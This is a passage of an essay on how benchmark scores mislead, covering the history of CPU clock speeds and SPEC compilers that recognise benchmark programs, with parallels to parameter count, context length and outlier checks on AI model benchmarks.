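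This was an improvement in principle, since the number now depended on running programs, but AMD chose the programs. The review site AnandTech counted 14 applications and games, Dataquest gave 35 benchmarks, and Tom's Hardware, in *High-Flying*, later counted 37. The list of 37 covered office work, digital media and 3D games. Tom's Hardware objected that some of the tests were up to four years old, that several of the games were unpopular, and that AMD had swapped a media-player file in SYSmark 2001, one of the suites.

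The first model numbers were also suspiciously regular. The four launch models ran at 1.33, 1.40, 1.47 and 1.53 GHz and were numbered 1500+, 1600+, 1700+ and 1800+. Across the range, the clock rate rises by 15% and the model number by 20%. The difference could arise if the older Athlon gained less and less from each extra megahertz, but such even steps suggest that AMD also wanted a tidy product list.

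AnandTech called AMD's ratings very conservative estimates of its chips' speed, because the older 1.4 GHz Athlon was already competitive with a 2 GHz Pentium 4. AMD had celebrated reaching 1 GHz before Intel in March 2000, and it turned against megahertz after Intel had taken the lead again, so its change of mind is weak evidence of when clock speed became misleading.

### Intel gives up clock speed

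Intel followed in 2004. At a briefing in March, it referred to its chips by processor numbers, calling a 3.4 GHz Pentium 4 the "550". Network Computing's *Hickory Dickory Dock, What Happened To The Clock?* (2004) quotes both companies' view that clock speed matters when other things are equal, but that other things are never equal.

On May 7, Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk, as Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported. It moved to chips with two processor cores, which can do more work without a higher clock rate. An Intel spokesperson told IT World Canada that engineering difficulties did not cause the cancellation. But in CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, Intel's president, Paul Otellini, attributed the change to "thermal considerations". He said Intel would otherwise have hit a "power wall", since it could not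 ship desktop processors that drew 150 watts. The first 1.5 GHz Pentium 4 had drawn 55 watts.

Otellini's account is more believable because it was awkward for Intel and because the design never reached the speeds Intel wanted. According to bit-tech's *Intel settles Pentium 4 benchmark fudging suit*, Intel had hoped for 10 GHz but barely reached 3.8 GHz before heat and power became unmanageable.

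Intel stopped selling chips by clock speed at about the time it could no longer raise it much. If cooling had been easier, Intel might well have gone on advertising gigahertz for years, and the number would have been no more valid. A company's decision to abandon a score is therefore weak evidence about whether the score is valid.

### Sales and lawsuits as evidence

Sales figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. *Intel Corporation Product Transitions and Demand Generation* (Erhun, Hopman and colleagues, 2005) describes Pentium 4 sales that fell short of expectations eight months after launch, while Intel had to speed up production of the desktop Pentium III to meet demand. Erhun and colleagues attribute the shortfall largely to a downturn in world markets, and Pentium 4 computers also cost more at first, so we can't infer from the shortfall that buyers recognized clock speed as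 a poor measure of performance. Separating these causes would require a comparison group of buyers who saw the same computers at the same prices without the clock speed on the label, which market history doesn't provide.

The lawsuits revealed internal Intel documents. Buyers sued in Illinois in 2002, claiming that the Pentium 4 was no faster than the Pentium III. The Appellate Court of Illinois, in *Barbara's Sales, Inc. v. Intel Corporation* (2006), quoted one of the documents: "We have taught the market that four is better than three." The court also described Intel documents in which most benchmarks showed either no gain or a loss for the new chip.

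That may be compatible with the gains Intel's engineers published, though the two seem to conflict. Intel also sold a 1.3 GHz Pentium 4, listed in Chao's *Preface* (2001) to the journal issue that carried the engineers' paper. At 0.75 of the Pentium III's speed per cycle, it would have run the Winstone test at about 0.98 of the speed of a 1 GHz Pentium III. The appellate opinion doesn't specify the benchmarks or clock speeds, so this is only a possible explanation.

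In *Barbara's Sales, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court reversed the appellate decision and held that the case could not proceed as a class action. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2007), the court also treated the challenged advertisements as puffery, meaning praise too vague to count as deception.

In a separate suit, filed in 2004 against Intel and Hewlett-Packard, the plaintiffs alleged that Intel had secretly written benchmarks to favour the Pentium 4, paid software companies for helpful optimizations, and disabled features of the Pentium III so that it would score lower (Gibbs Mura, the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Intel and HP Pentium 4 Class Action Lawsuit*). The parties settled in June 2014, the day before the trial. Intel agreed to pay $15 to each eligible buyer and to donate $4 million in money or products for educational use. Neither company admitted liability,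 and both considered the two disputed suites, WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001, entirely fair (The Register, *FIFTEEN whole dollars on offer for cranky Pentium 4 buyers*, 2014). No court tested the allegations at trial, and a company may settle a weak case to save legal costs. SYSmark 2001 was also one of the suites AMD used to set its model numbers.

The market rejected clock speed as a measure of performance long after engineers had explained the problem with it. Microprocessor Report's *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed* (2000) warned three months before the chip's launch that deep pipelines usually complete fewer instructions per cycle, especially in office software. Reviewers measured slower results as soon as the chip went on sale. AMD introduced model numbers 11 months after the launch, and Intel followed more than three years after it. The settlement came more than 13 years after the launch.

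### Why buyers kept using it

Clock speed was a reasonable way to compare chips of the same design. Two such chips execute the same number of instructions when running the same program, and cycles per instruction change little, so the chip with the higher clock rate should be faster. But the gain in speed is usually smaller than the increase in clock rate. If a program takes 2 seconds at 1.5 GHz and spends half a second of that waiting for memory, a 2 GHz version of the chip shortens only the other 1.5 seconds. The total falls to 1.625 seconds, so a 33% faster clock makes the program run 23% faster.

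Buyers also needed something simple. Network Computing listed what a careful buyer would have to compare instead, including cache size, bus size and memory layout, and doubted that anyone but a hardware enthusiast would want to. Intel had tried its own index, iCOMP, in the 1990s. Chu thought AMD's extra numbers might just confuse people. A simple number that gets most comparisons right within one product line is useful, and it caused problems mainly when buyers used it to compare different designs.

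### Parameter count

The closest AI equivalent of clock speed is parameter count, the number of values in a model that training adjusts. Developers often put it in a model's name, where "70B" means 70 billion parameters. Like clock speed, parameter count is one factor in a product. The computation needed to train a standard language model is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word.

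*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) showed that a smaller model trained on more data can outperform a larger one, much as a chip with a slower clock can outperform one with a faster clock. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60%.

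The parameter count has also become ambiguous, because many recent models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Quoting only the larger figure is a little like quoting peak MIPS.

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025) estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match each open model's benchmark results, and divided that by the model's actual size. The best ratio doubled about every three and a half months. By that estimate, parameter counts are barely comparable between models released a year apart. The method closely resembles AMD's, which expressed a new chip's speed as the clock rate an older design would need to match it. Both methods have the same weakness, which is that the result rises with benchmark scores even if ability doesn't. Contamination in newer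 models, for example, would raise the ratio.

Parameter count can be defended on the same grounds as clock speed, since a larger model is usually better than a smaller one trained the same way on the same data. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it declined to publish GPT-4's size in 2023, so readers can't infer from that decision whether parameter count had stopped being informative.

### Context length

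Advertised context length, like peak MIPS, is a limit. It is the maximum number of tokens a model will accept at once, but the model may not use all of a long document well.

Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) tested how well models use long texts in *NoLiMa*. They hid one sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching words. For example, the sentence might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. GPT-4o was advertised as handling 128,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text accuracy by that length.

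The study defined effective length as the longest text at which a model kept at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 2,000, despite an advertised length of 2 million. A buyer who chose between them by advertised length would have picked the worse model for this kind of question.

Effective length depends heavily on the task, though. *RULER* (2024), by Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, used different tasks, many of them easier to solve by matching words, and a different passing mark. Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed at 128,000 tokens, the longest text tested. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures shouldn't be applied to current ones. But a buyer can run this kind of test as soon as a new model comes out, using documents and questions like their own, without waiting for its developer to stop advertising the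 number.

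## Uneven scores inside a suite

When testers publish a separate result for every benchmark in a suite, a reader can check whether one has moved far from the rest. This is the easiest evidence to get because it requires no new tests. SPEC has published individual results since its first suite because, as Mashey (1995) explains in *gcc as benchmark?*, it is always hard to know how much of a buyer's workload a given program represents.

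A better chip usually speeds up many programs, though by different amounts. A compiler trick that works on only one program doesn't change the other programs' scores, so that program's score stands out.

### matrix300

matrix300 was one of six floating-point programs in SPEC's 1989 suite, meaning programs that calculate mainly with fractional numbers. It did nothing except multiply matrices. According to *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, 99% of its running time went into a single line of code.

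In late 1991, SPEC's reports included results for an IBM Powerstation 550 with two versions of its compiler. The enhanced version made matrix300 more than nine times faster and gave it a SPECratio of 729.8, while the other nine programs had ratios from just over 30 to just over 140. The only other program to gain was nasa7, which also contains matrix calculations. The remaining eight ran at essentially the same speed with either compiler.

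Several companies besides IBM bought or developed similar software. In *Updated SPEC Benchmarks Released*, Case (1992) identifies the main product as KAP, a program from Kuck & Associates that rearranges Fortran code before the compiler translates it. Case estimates that KAP could raise the matrix300 ratio at least fivefold.

### Cache blocking

The speedup came from a technique called cache blocking. To multiply two matrices of 300 by 300 numbers, A and B, a program must calculate 90,000 results. For each one, it takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies 300 pairs of numbers and adds up the products, for 27 million multiplications in all. At eight bytes per number, each matrix fills 720 kilobytes. A cache of 64 kilobytes, for example, would hold less than a tenth of one matrix.

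A simple program calculates one row of results at a time. It can keep the row of A in the cache, but it needs every column of B, and the later columns push out the earlier ones, so it has to fetch all of B from main memory again for the next row. Over 300 rows, it fetches 27 million numbers from B, and the processor spends much of its time waiting for them.

A blocked program does the same calculation in a different order:

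1. It divides each matrix into 36 square tiles of 50 by 50 numbers. A tile takes up 20 kilobytes, so three tiles fit in the cache together.
2. It loads one tile of A and one of B, and calculates everything that this pair contributes to one tile of results. That takes 125,000 multiplications but only 5,000 numbers from memory, because the program uses each number 50 times while it is in the cache.
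3. It keeps the tile of results in the cache and repeats the second step until six pairs of tiles have completed it.
4. It moves on to the next tile of results.

Each of the 36 tiles of results has six pairs, for a total of 216. The program fetches 1.08 million numbers from A and B, about a twenty-fifth of the original traffic, but it still does 216 × 125,000 = 27 million multiplications.

An exercise in the same textbook supplement wrongly states that blocking cuts the number of instructions from order n³ to order n², where n is the width of the matrix. The count above contradicts this, as does the supplement's own caption, which attributes the speedup to fewer memory accesses. Memory traffic doesn't fall to order n² either if the cache stays the same size. With tiles of width b, the program fetches 2n³/b numbers, so doubling n still multiplies the traffic by eight.

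matrix300 had another weakness that did put its arithmetic at risk. Its input numbers were constants in the source code, and Case points out that an aggressive compiler could use them to eliminate most of the work. For the 1992 suite, SPEC dropped matrix300 and made every program read its input from files.

SPEC had chosen matrix300 to exercise the memory system. After blocking, the program hardly used main memory, so its score became a poor measure of that system's performance.

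### What one program does to the average

A ninefold speedup on one of ten programs multiplies their geometric mean by 9^(1/10), or about 1.25. In December 1991, SPEC also began to publish separate scores for the integer and floating-point programs. The same speedup on one of the six floating-point programs multiplies their geometric mean by 9^(1/6), or about 1.44. The floating-point score suited scientists better, but it gave matrix300 more weight.

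A reader can remove a suspicious program from the average with a pocket calculator. If the overall score G is the geometric mean of n ratios, and the suspicious ratio is r, the mean of the others is

(Gⁿ / r)^(1/(n−1)).

This shows how much the overall score depends on one program, although the program may deserve some of its lead.

### 179.art and 171.swim

The next famous outlier was the art benchmark in CPU2000, which SPEC introduced in 2000. SPEC's *179.art* describes a neural network that learns what a helicopter and an airplane look like and then searches for them in a thermal image. Compiler engineers found that they could speed up the benchmark by rearranging its data. GCC developer pinskia (2007) explains in *reorder class data members to minimize space waste* that the "art hack" turns an array of structures into a structure of arrays.

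Suppose a program stores a record of eight 8-byte numbers for each artificial neuron, and memory delivers data 64 bytes at a time. A loop that needs one number from each record fetches 64 bytes to use 8 bytes. If the compiler stores all the first numbers together, then all the second numbers, and so on, each fetch brings in eight useful numbers, and the loop needs an eighth of the memory traffic.

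SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for a Sun machine in June gives art a ratio of 18.1 with common compiler settings, close to the 17.7 of a program called galgel. With settings chosen for each program, art reached 43.4 and galgel stayed the same. By November, art's lead was there with common settings too. SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2001) for a Sun Blade 1000 gives art 8,176 and galgel 1,463. (The June figures use different units, because the machine ran two copies of each program at once.)

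The gap between the two kinds of settings was an early sign, but it was not specific to art. In June, another program, applu, also more than doubled its ratio with individual settings, from 3.93 to 9.04, but applu never became an outlier like art.

SPEC's *CFP2000 Result* (2003) for a Sun Fire V1280 lists a score of 7,535 for the program art and scores from 303 to 1,498 for the other 13 programs. The overall score is 733. Without art, it would be about 613, so this one program raised the overall score by about 20%.

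McCalpin (2003), in *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark*, estimated that the art hack alone made the program 7.1 times faster on early 900 MHz Sun systems. McCalpin worked on processors at IBM, a competitor, but Sun's official results show the same outlier. The post focused on a newer optimization that made 171.swim 4.6 times faster on the V1280 when running several copies at once. Together, the two speedups raised the geometric mean of the 14 programs by a factor of (7.1 × 4.6)^(1/14), or about 28%.

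swim simulates the flow of shallow water in small time steps. McCalpin thought Sun's compiler was probably using "time-skewing", which carries one part of the grid through several time steps before moving to the next part. Like cache blocking, this saves memory traffic and hardly any arithmetic.

swim's speedup is much harder to notice than art's. In the V1280 result for a single copy, swim scored 867 with common settings and 1,948 with individual ones, which included the new optimization. But galgel scored 1,798 with individual settings, so a reader looking for an unusually high number would see nothing odd about swim. A program that starts near the bottom can gain a great deal from tuning and end up level with the others.

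Changes in scores are therefore more informative than the scores themselves. If the same machine has been tested with two compilers, a reader can divide each program's new ratio by its old one and compare the result with the suite's median quotient. For matrix300, the quotient was over 9 and the median was about 1. The median is safer than the mean here because one huge gain barely affects it.

### 462.libquantum

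One program in SPEC's 2006 suite was an even larger outlier. SPEC's *462.libquantum* describes the program, which simulates a quantum computer and uses it to factor a number. Its score did not stand out in a result from SPEC (2007), but by April 2011, SPEC (2011) had published a result in which it scored far above the other programs. In July, SPEC (2011) published another result for the same model of chip with a slightly newer compiler. The most extreme of the four results is one that Hewlett Packard Enterprise submitted to SPEC (2017).

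The table compares libquantum with h264ref, a video-encoding program from the same suite, using common compiler settings. The machines ran different numbers of copies, so only the last column can be compared between rows.

| Result | Intel compiler | libquantum | h264ref | libquantum ÷ h264ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, Core 2 Duo, two copies | 10.0 | 33.3 | 60.9 | 0.55 |
| April 2011, Core i7, eight copies | 12.0, February build | 825 | 223 | 3.7 |
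| July 2011, Core i7, eight copies | 12.0, March build | 970 | 226 | 4.3 |
| 2017, 24-core Xeon, one copy | 17.0 | 6,900 | 59.5 | 116 |

The two results from 2011 came from the same model of chip with the same amount of memory. From one to the other, libquantum's score rose 18% and h264ref's about 1%. The newer compiler is by far the most likely cause.

In 2017, the program ran in three seconds, compared with nearly six hours on SPEC's reference machine. This was partly because the compiler automatically divided the program among the machine's 24 cores. That might account for a factor of about 24, which would still leave a ratio of nearly 290, more than three times the next-highest program's ratio of 86.1. Better use of memory, or the extra cache that comes with more cores, may explain the rest.

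The machine's overall score was 68.1. Without libquantum, one of the twelve programs, it would have been about 44.7, so that one program raised the overall score by 52%. On a logarithmic scale, libquantum's score was more than 12 standard deviations above the mean of the other 11 programs.

Anyone who ran that simulation on an otherwise idle machine would get the speedup. But a buyer with 24 separate jobs would already be keeping all the cores busy, and would gain nothing from dividing each job among them. Mashey raised this objection in 1996, when SPEC already allowed automatic parallelization. Once parallelization affected the basic scores, buyers could no longer easily tell whether a high score came from fast processors or just from using several of them.

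*Apple A12 SPEC CPU2006 results* (Ertl, 2018) compares a vendor's figures with the review site AnandTech's measurements of a similar Intel Xeon. On the program libquantum, AnandTech measured 102 and the vendor reported 7,860. The next-largest difference, on hmmer, was about threefold. The vendor's geometric mean across all twelve programs is about twice AnandTech's, but without libquantum it is about 1.5 times as high. The vendor's chip had a slightly faster clock, so compilers don't explain all of the remaining difference.

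### A hint, but not proof

An outlier may come from an optimization that is useful elsewhere. Case considered cache blocking an important advance in compilers, and Mashey described what happened to matrix300 as a side effect of real progress. In their view, the fault lay in the weight the suite gave to one simple program, and nobody had cheated. Suppose matrix multiplication takes up 2% of a buyer's computing time. Making it nine times faster speeds up the whole workload by a factor of 1/(0.98 + 0.02/9), or about 1.8%, but raises the average of SPEC's ten programs by 25%.

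Several kinds of tuning for a benchmark can produce the same uneven scores, and Mashey ranked them from sensible to dishonest. In the most sensible kind, engineers use the benchmark to find general weaknesses in their compiler. In a more doubtful kind, they add optimizations that rarely help other programs. In the most dishonest kind, the compiler recognises the benchmark. Mashey recalled a Fortran compiler that searched its input for "DONGARRA", the name of Linpack's author, and produced perfect code if it found it.

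Weicker (1995), in *An Example of Benchmark Obsolescence*, drew the same conclusion when discussing eqntott, another program that spent most of its time in a few lines of code. Weicker wrote that an unusually high SPECratio could "hint at problematic practices" but did not prove them, because legal and generally useful optimizations that SPEC encouraged could also produce one.

Swim shows how hard the distinction can be to draw. McCalpin doubted that Sun's optimization would work on many other programs, since even small changes to the source code might defeat it. But IBM had done special work on swim too. McCalpin (2001) explains in *Has Sun broken SPECfp2k?* that the program contained a loop that summed values so scientists could check for errors. The previous version ran this loop about once every 800 steps. The CPU2000 version ran it at every step, and an extra line of code stopped many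 compilers from putting it in an efficient order. Most machines with caches lost at least half their speed on the program.

McCalpin, a former professor of ocean modelling, would have corrected the code if it had come from a customer. SPEC's rules prohibited changes to the source code, so IBM's compiler team had to write an analysis that recognised this kind of loop. The resulting optimization was narrow and corrected for a fault in the benchmark, so some of swim's later gains were a recovery from an artificially low score. McCalpin also asked how many variations of the loop a compiler would have to recognise before the optimization counted as general-purpose, which cannot be determined from the scores.

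A suite's designers can estimate beforehand which programs are vulnerable. If a fraction f of a program's running time goes into one piece of code, removing that piece makes the program 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Matrix300 spends 99% of its time in one line, so the limit is a factor of 100. If no piece of code takes more than 20% of the time, a trick that works on only one piece can speed up the program by at most 25%, which would raise the mean score of a ten-program suite by about 2%.

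*Eccentric and fragile benchmarks* (Vandierendonck and De Bosschere, 2004) calls a program "fragile" if a single bottleneck determines almost all of its running time, and "eccentric" if it behaves unlike the rest of the suite. An eccentric program may be worth keeping for that reason. Dropping every outlier would remove both kinds and leave the suite less varied.

SPEC advises looking at all the scores in a suite, and the individual scores were public and easy to obtain. But Weicker (2002), in *Benchmarking*, observed that customers rarely looked beyond the overall score.

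### How closely AI benchmarks agree

Whether an AI model's score on one test is odd depends on how closely scores on different tests usually agree. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

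Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. The correlations may be much lower among models released within a few months of each other, which are the ones buyers usually choose between.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to scores from many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles a measure of general capability.

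A much smaller second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they did well at multi-step computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. A single underlying ability might improve performance on almost everything, or models might have many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. Either would produce similar correlations. Epoch AI regards the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents and its models have not become equally exceptional at mathematics. If that explanation is right, uneven scores are a normal result of developers' priorities, and a high score on one test is weaker evidence of tuning.

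### Residuals as a warning sign

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for comparing models that may not have taken the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Epoch AI also publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. In simplified form, the curve is

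expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores rise with capability.

A model's residual is its actual score minus its expected score. If a = 1, C = 2 and D = 1, the expected score is 73%, so a model that scores 90% has a residual of 17 percentage points. Residuals in percentage points are awkward to compare, because a model with an expected score of 95% can exceed it by at most 5 points. It is better to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected value is then 1 and the actual value about 2.2, so the residual is about 1.2. If scores on this benchmark typically differ from their expected values by 0.4 in log-odds, this model is three times the usual distance above its expected value.

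The check is more reliable if the reader estimates the model's capability without the suspicious test, since an inflated score also raises the estimate. It also helps to set the threshold according to the number of tests. If errors are normally distributed and a model has scores on all 41 tests, about one score will be more than two standard deviations too high by chance. With a threshold of three standard deviations, roughly one model in 18 will have a score that far off by chance.

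The next step is to compare the score with results on other tests of the same skill. If a model does unexpectedly well on five coding benchmarks, its developer has probably made it good at coding. If it does so on only one, and the others are equally difficult, contamination or tuning becomes more plausible. An unusually low score is also worth checking, because it may reflect a weakness in the model or a faulty grader, as with Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench.

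AI outliers will usually be smaller than libquantum, because a model that would score 85% without having seen the answers can gain at most 15 points from seeing them. Looking for outliers therefore becomes a less sensitive check as benchmark scores approach 100%.

### A high rank and a high rate of guessing

Uneven results can also show that a composite score leaves out something the reader cares about. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, records whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge. A model that often guesses can still rank high on a composite index if it does well on most other tests.

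Suppose one model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest, for 240 wrong answers. Another answers 550 correctly and guesses wrong on 10% of the rest, for 45 wrong answers. If the score counts only correct answers, the first model ranks higher, even though it is wrong more than five times as often.

A model that often guesses may still be as good at the tasks in the index as its overall rank indicates. But someone who wants a model to look up facts, and who can't check every answer, should give the guessing rate much more weight. Tests that give zero points for both wrong answers and blanks may encourage guessing, since a guess can then only raise the score. If so, optimizing a model for many ordinary benchmarks could raise its scores on all of them while making it less reliable.

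### Inflation that every test shares

The score on test i rises by g + s_i, where g is the general gain and s_i is the narrow gain on that test. Subtracting the suite's average rise removes g and leaves s_i minus the mean narrow gain. But the mean narrow gain is the inflation, so the subtraction removes that too.

Suppose tuning adds 10 points to one test in a suite of ten. This inflates the average by 1 point, and the tuned test stands 9 points above the average. If tuning adds 10 points to all ten tests, it inflates the average by 10 points and no test stands out.

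Processor suites had problems of this kind that affected every program. Computer makers almost always used Intel's own reference compilers to produce SPEC results for Intel-based machines, and in 1996 Mashey asked how many software developers used them. If few did, the compilers would have raised scores across the whole suite, with no outlier, without an equal gain for buyers' programs. Case reports a Hewlett-Packard analysis in which every program in the 1992 suite made light demands on the instruction cache, which holds a program's code. Case noted that real programs may do the same, but if they demand more, a machine with a small instruction cache would have looked too good on all 20 programs.

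The common factor in AI scores has the same limitation. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes what an index of general capability measures as a propensity to get high scores across benchmarks, although the term sounds like a property of the model. A developer might raise that propensity by training on exam-style questions, or on a large collection of web text that happens to contain many public tests. Both could lift most scores together, and the shared rise would register as capability in a statistical model.

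Epoch AI suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark of unusual tasks and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. But it acknowledges that outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

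## Tests altered in ways that should not matter

An unusual score is only a hint, but someone who has the test can investigate further. They can change a program or question in a way that should not matter to a system with the ability being tested, then run it again. A compiler that has become better at handling lists of numbers in general should also speed up a program that differs from the benchmark in one small detail. A model that can do school mathematics should still answer correctly when a name or price in the question changes. A large drop in score on the altered version suggests that part of the original score was specific to the original version.

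Comparing scores on original and altered items is easier to interpret than comparing scores on original and new items, because each altered copy differs from its original in a known way. But the alteration has to be harmless, which is much easier to establish for a compiler than for a language model.

### The comparison routine in eqntott

The program 023.eqntott, part of SPEC's 1989 and 1992 suites, converts logical equations into truth tables. Weicker reports that it spent 79% to 85% of its running time in one short routine that compares two lists of 16-bit numbers. Eliminating that time would have made the program 4.8 to 6.7 times as fast. SPEC knew how much time the routine took when it adopted the program for the 1992 suite, but thought no compiler would find a way to trivialize the routine.

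The routine works through the two lists in step:

1. It reads the next number from each list.
2. If either number is 2, it changes that number to 0.
3. If the two numbers now differ, it stops and returns −1 or 1, depending on which is smaller.
4. If they are equal, it moves on to the next pair. If it reaches the end of the lists, it returns 0.

Most of the time goes into reading memory and running the "if" tests, which are slow when the processor guesses their outcome wrongly. Compiler engineers tried to reduce both. Some compilers unrolled the loop, repeating its code so that the processor does more work between jumps back to the start. This helps most programs with loops. Some added a test after step 1 that skips to the next pair if the two numbers are equal, which avoids the tests in step 2. Others read two or four numbers at once, because a processor can fetch 32 or 64 bits as easily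 as 16. If two blocks of four numbers are identical, the program can skip all four pairs. Otherwise, it still has to check each pair, because a 2 and a 0 count as equal.

Weicker considered the combined reads legitimate if the compiler implemented them properly, but noted that they helped eqntott much more than most programs. Andy Glew, an Intel engineer who had worked on the optimization, defended it more strongly in *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers* (1995), calling it a general-purpose improvement for any program that handles lists of 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and saying that the computer maker DEC had used it first. Glew thought the earlier rearrangements of eqntott's "if" tests were "a lot dirtier", because a compiler had no reason to make them without first measuring how the program behaved.

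Mashey discussed the question with Cliff Click, a compiler engineer at Motorola, in January 1996. They agreed that combined reads would be a real advance if a compiler applied them widely, for example to a filter that runs over a large image. But Click said the general version was hard to write, so compilers usually searched for code that closely matched eqntott and applied the trick only there. Readers therefore could not tell from eqntott's score or a description of the technique whether a given compiler applied it widely or only to code like eqntott's.

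### Programs that were almost eqntott

Christopher Glaeser of Nullstone, a company that sold compiler tests, wrote programs to test how compilers handled code similar to the eqntott benchmark. *EQNTOTT-Specific Optimizations* (Glaeser, 1995) describes two faults that these programs exposed. Some compilers produced excellent code for eqntott but poor code for programs that were only slightly different. Others produced eqntott's fast code for programs that looked similar but did something else, so those programs gave wrong answers.

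Suppose someone changes one of the routine's return values from 1 to 2. This doesn't affect how the program reads or compares the lists, so a general optimization should still work. A compiler that stopped producing the fast code after the change would very probably be matching a pattern taken from the benchmark.

Changing a variable's data type can expose a compiler optimization that gives wrong answers. In a post from November 1995, Glaeser gives an example in which one variable is signed, so it can hold negative numbers, and the other is unsigned, so it can't. The program changes any 2 to −1, where eqntott would change it to 0. If both variables hold 2, the signed one becomes −1, but the unsigned one becomes 65,535, the 16-bit number with the same pattern of bits, so the two values now differ. If the compiler has added eqntott's early test, the program compares the original 2s, finds them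 equal and wrongly skips the pair.

Glaeser (1996), in *EQNTOTT-specific optimizers revisited*, added two more tests. One used a wider range of input values than eqntott's data, to catch compilers that assumed a narrow range. The other changed where the lists began in memory. On some processors, a program can read 32 bits at once only from an address divisible by four, but a 16-bit number may begin at any even address. A compiler that combined reads without checking the address would pass on eqntott but fail on the altered copy.

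Mashey recalled a similar earlier case with Dhrystone. A compiler had made the program copy text faster by assuming that the text started at a convenient address. When someone moved the text to a different but legal address, the program crashed.

In May 1997, Glaeser wrote that at least five major suppliers of chips, computers and compilers had generated incorrect code for eqntott, all because of attempts to improve its score, and that some compilers still had these defects. Nullstone had a commercial interest in publicising compiler faults, but Glaeser had also published the source code of the tests, so anyone with the compilers could check.

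The combination of speed and correctness on an altered copy helps to separate the possible explanations for a high score.

| What the compiler has | Speed on a similar program | Answers on a similar program |
|---|---|---|
| A general improvement | Fast | Right |
| A rule that recognises only the benchmark | Slow | Right |
| A faulty optimization applied too widely | Fast | Wrong |

Weicker proposed almost the same criteria. An optimization should produce correct code for all programs and speed up those that resemble the benchmark. But designing the test programs was "still more of an art", because someone had to guess which details a compiler relied on. A compiler may pass the tests on several altered copies of the benchmark and still fail on another.

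### Intel's correction of January 1996

Intel (1996) announced on January 5 that a bug in a test version of its compiler had led it to overstate SPECint92, the combined score for six integer programs, by about 10%. The error affected results published since September 1995 for Pentium chips of 100 MHz and above, and results for the Pentium Pro, introduced in November. Intel had used the compiler on eqntott, one of the six programs, and the combined score had risen by 15% to 18%.

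SPECint92 is the geometric mean of six programs' scores, so if only eqntott got faster, its speedup is the sixth power of the rise in the combined score. A rise of 15% to 18% would then mean that eqntott ran about 2.3 (1.15⁶) to 2.7 (1.18⁶) times as fast. The 10% overstatement corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 (1.10⁶). If the 15% to 18% includes the effect of the bug, as Intel's statement implies, a correct version of the optimization would have made eqntott only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast and raised SPECint92 by about 5% to 7%.

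Even that smaller gain was probably limited to a narrow range of programs. In January 1996, Microprocessor Report described how Intel's compiler searched for particular sequences in eqntott and replaced them with hand-optimized code. SPEC's rules permitted this, and many vendors did it. The newsletter's account is compatible with Glew's defence, which was about what the technique could do, not how the compiler decided when to use it.

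Intel's correction therefore removed only the wrong code. A buyer who never ran a program like eqntott would have gained nothing from the correct version either, so for that buyer the whole 15% to 18% was inflation. Intel had said something similar in its performance brief. It acknowledged that the gain on eqntott was far larger than expected and encouraged buyers to use the newer SPEC95 suite, which left the program out.

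SPEC checked every program's output, but the check missed the error because, according to Click, the faulty code could leave the loop too early and still produce the right answer on SPEC's data. The individual scores were not much help in finding it either. In a result SPEC (1995) published for a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, eqntott had a ratio of 846, but a spreadsheet program, 072.sc, had 839, and the other four programs ranged from 162 to 386. Mashey mentions that somebody had also been "clever" with the spreadsheet benchmark, taking advantage of an output check that covered too little, so a reader might have been right to suspect both high scores.

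Motorola, which made competing chips, became suspicious of the eqntott score, examined the compiled program and found the error. Down To Earth's *A slip of speed* (1996) quotes Linley Gwennap, the editor of Microprocessor Report, who hoped the episode would lead to third-party testing.

### School mathematics with new numbers

An engineer can check that a changed return value takes no extra work to compute. The best-known AI experiment with altered copies of a test is difficult to interpret because nobody can check as directly that the changed questions are no harder for a language model.

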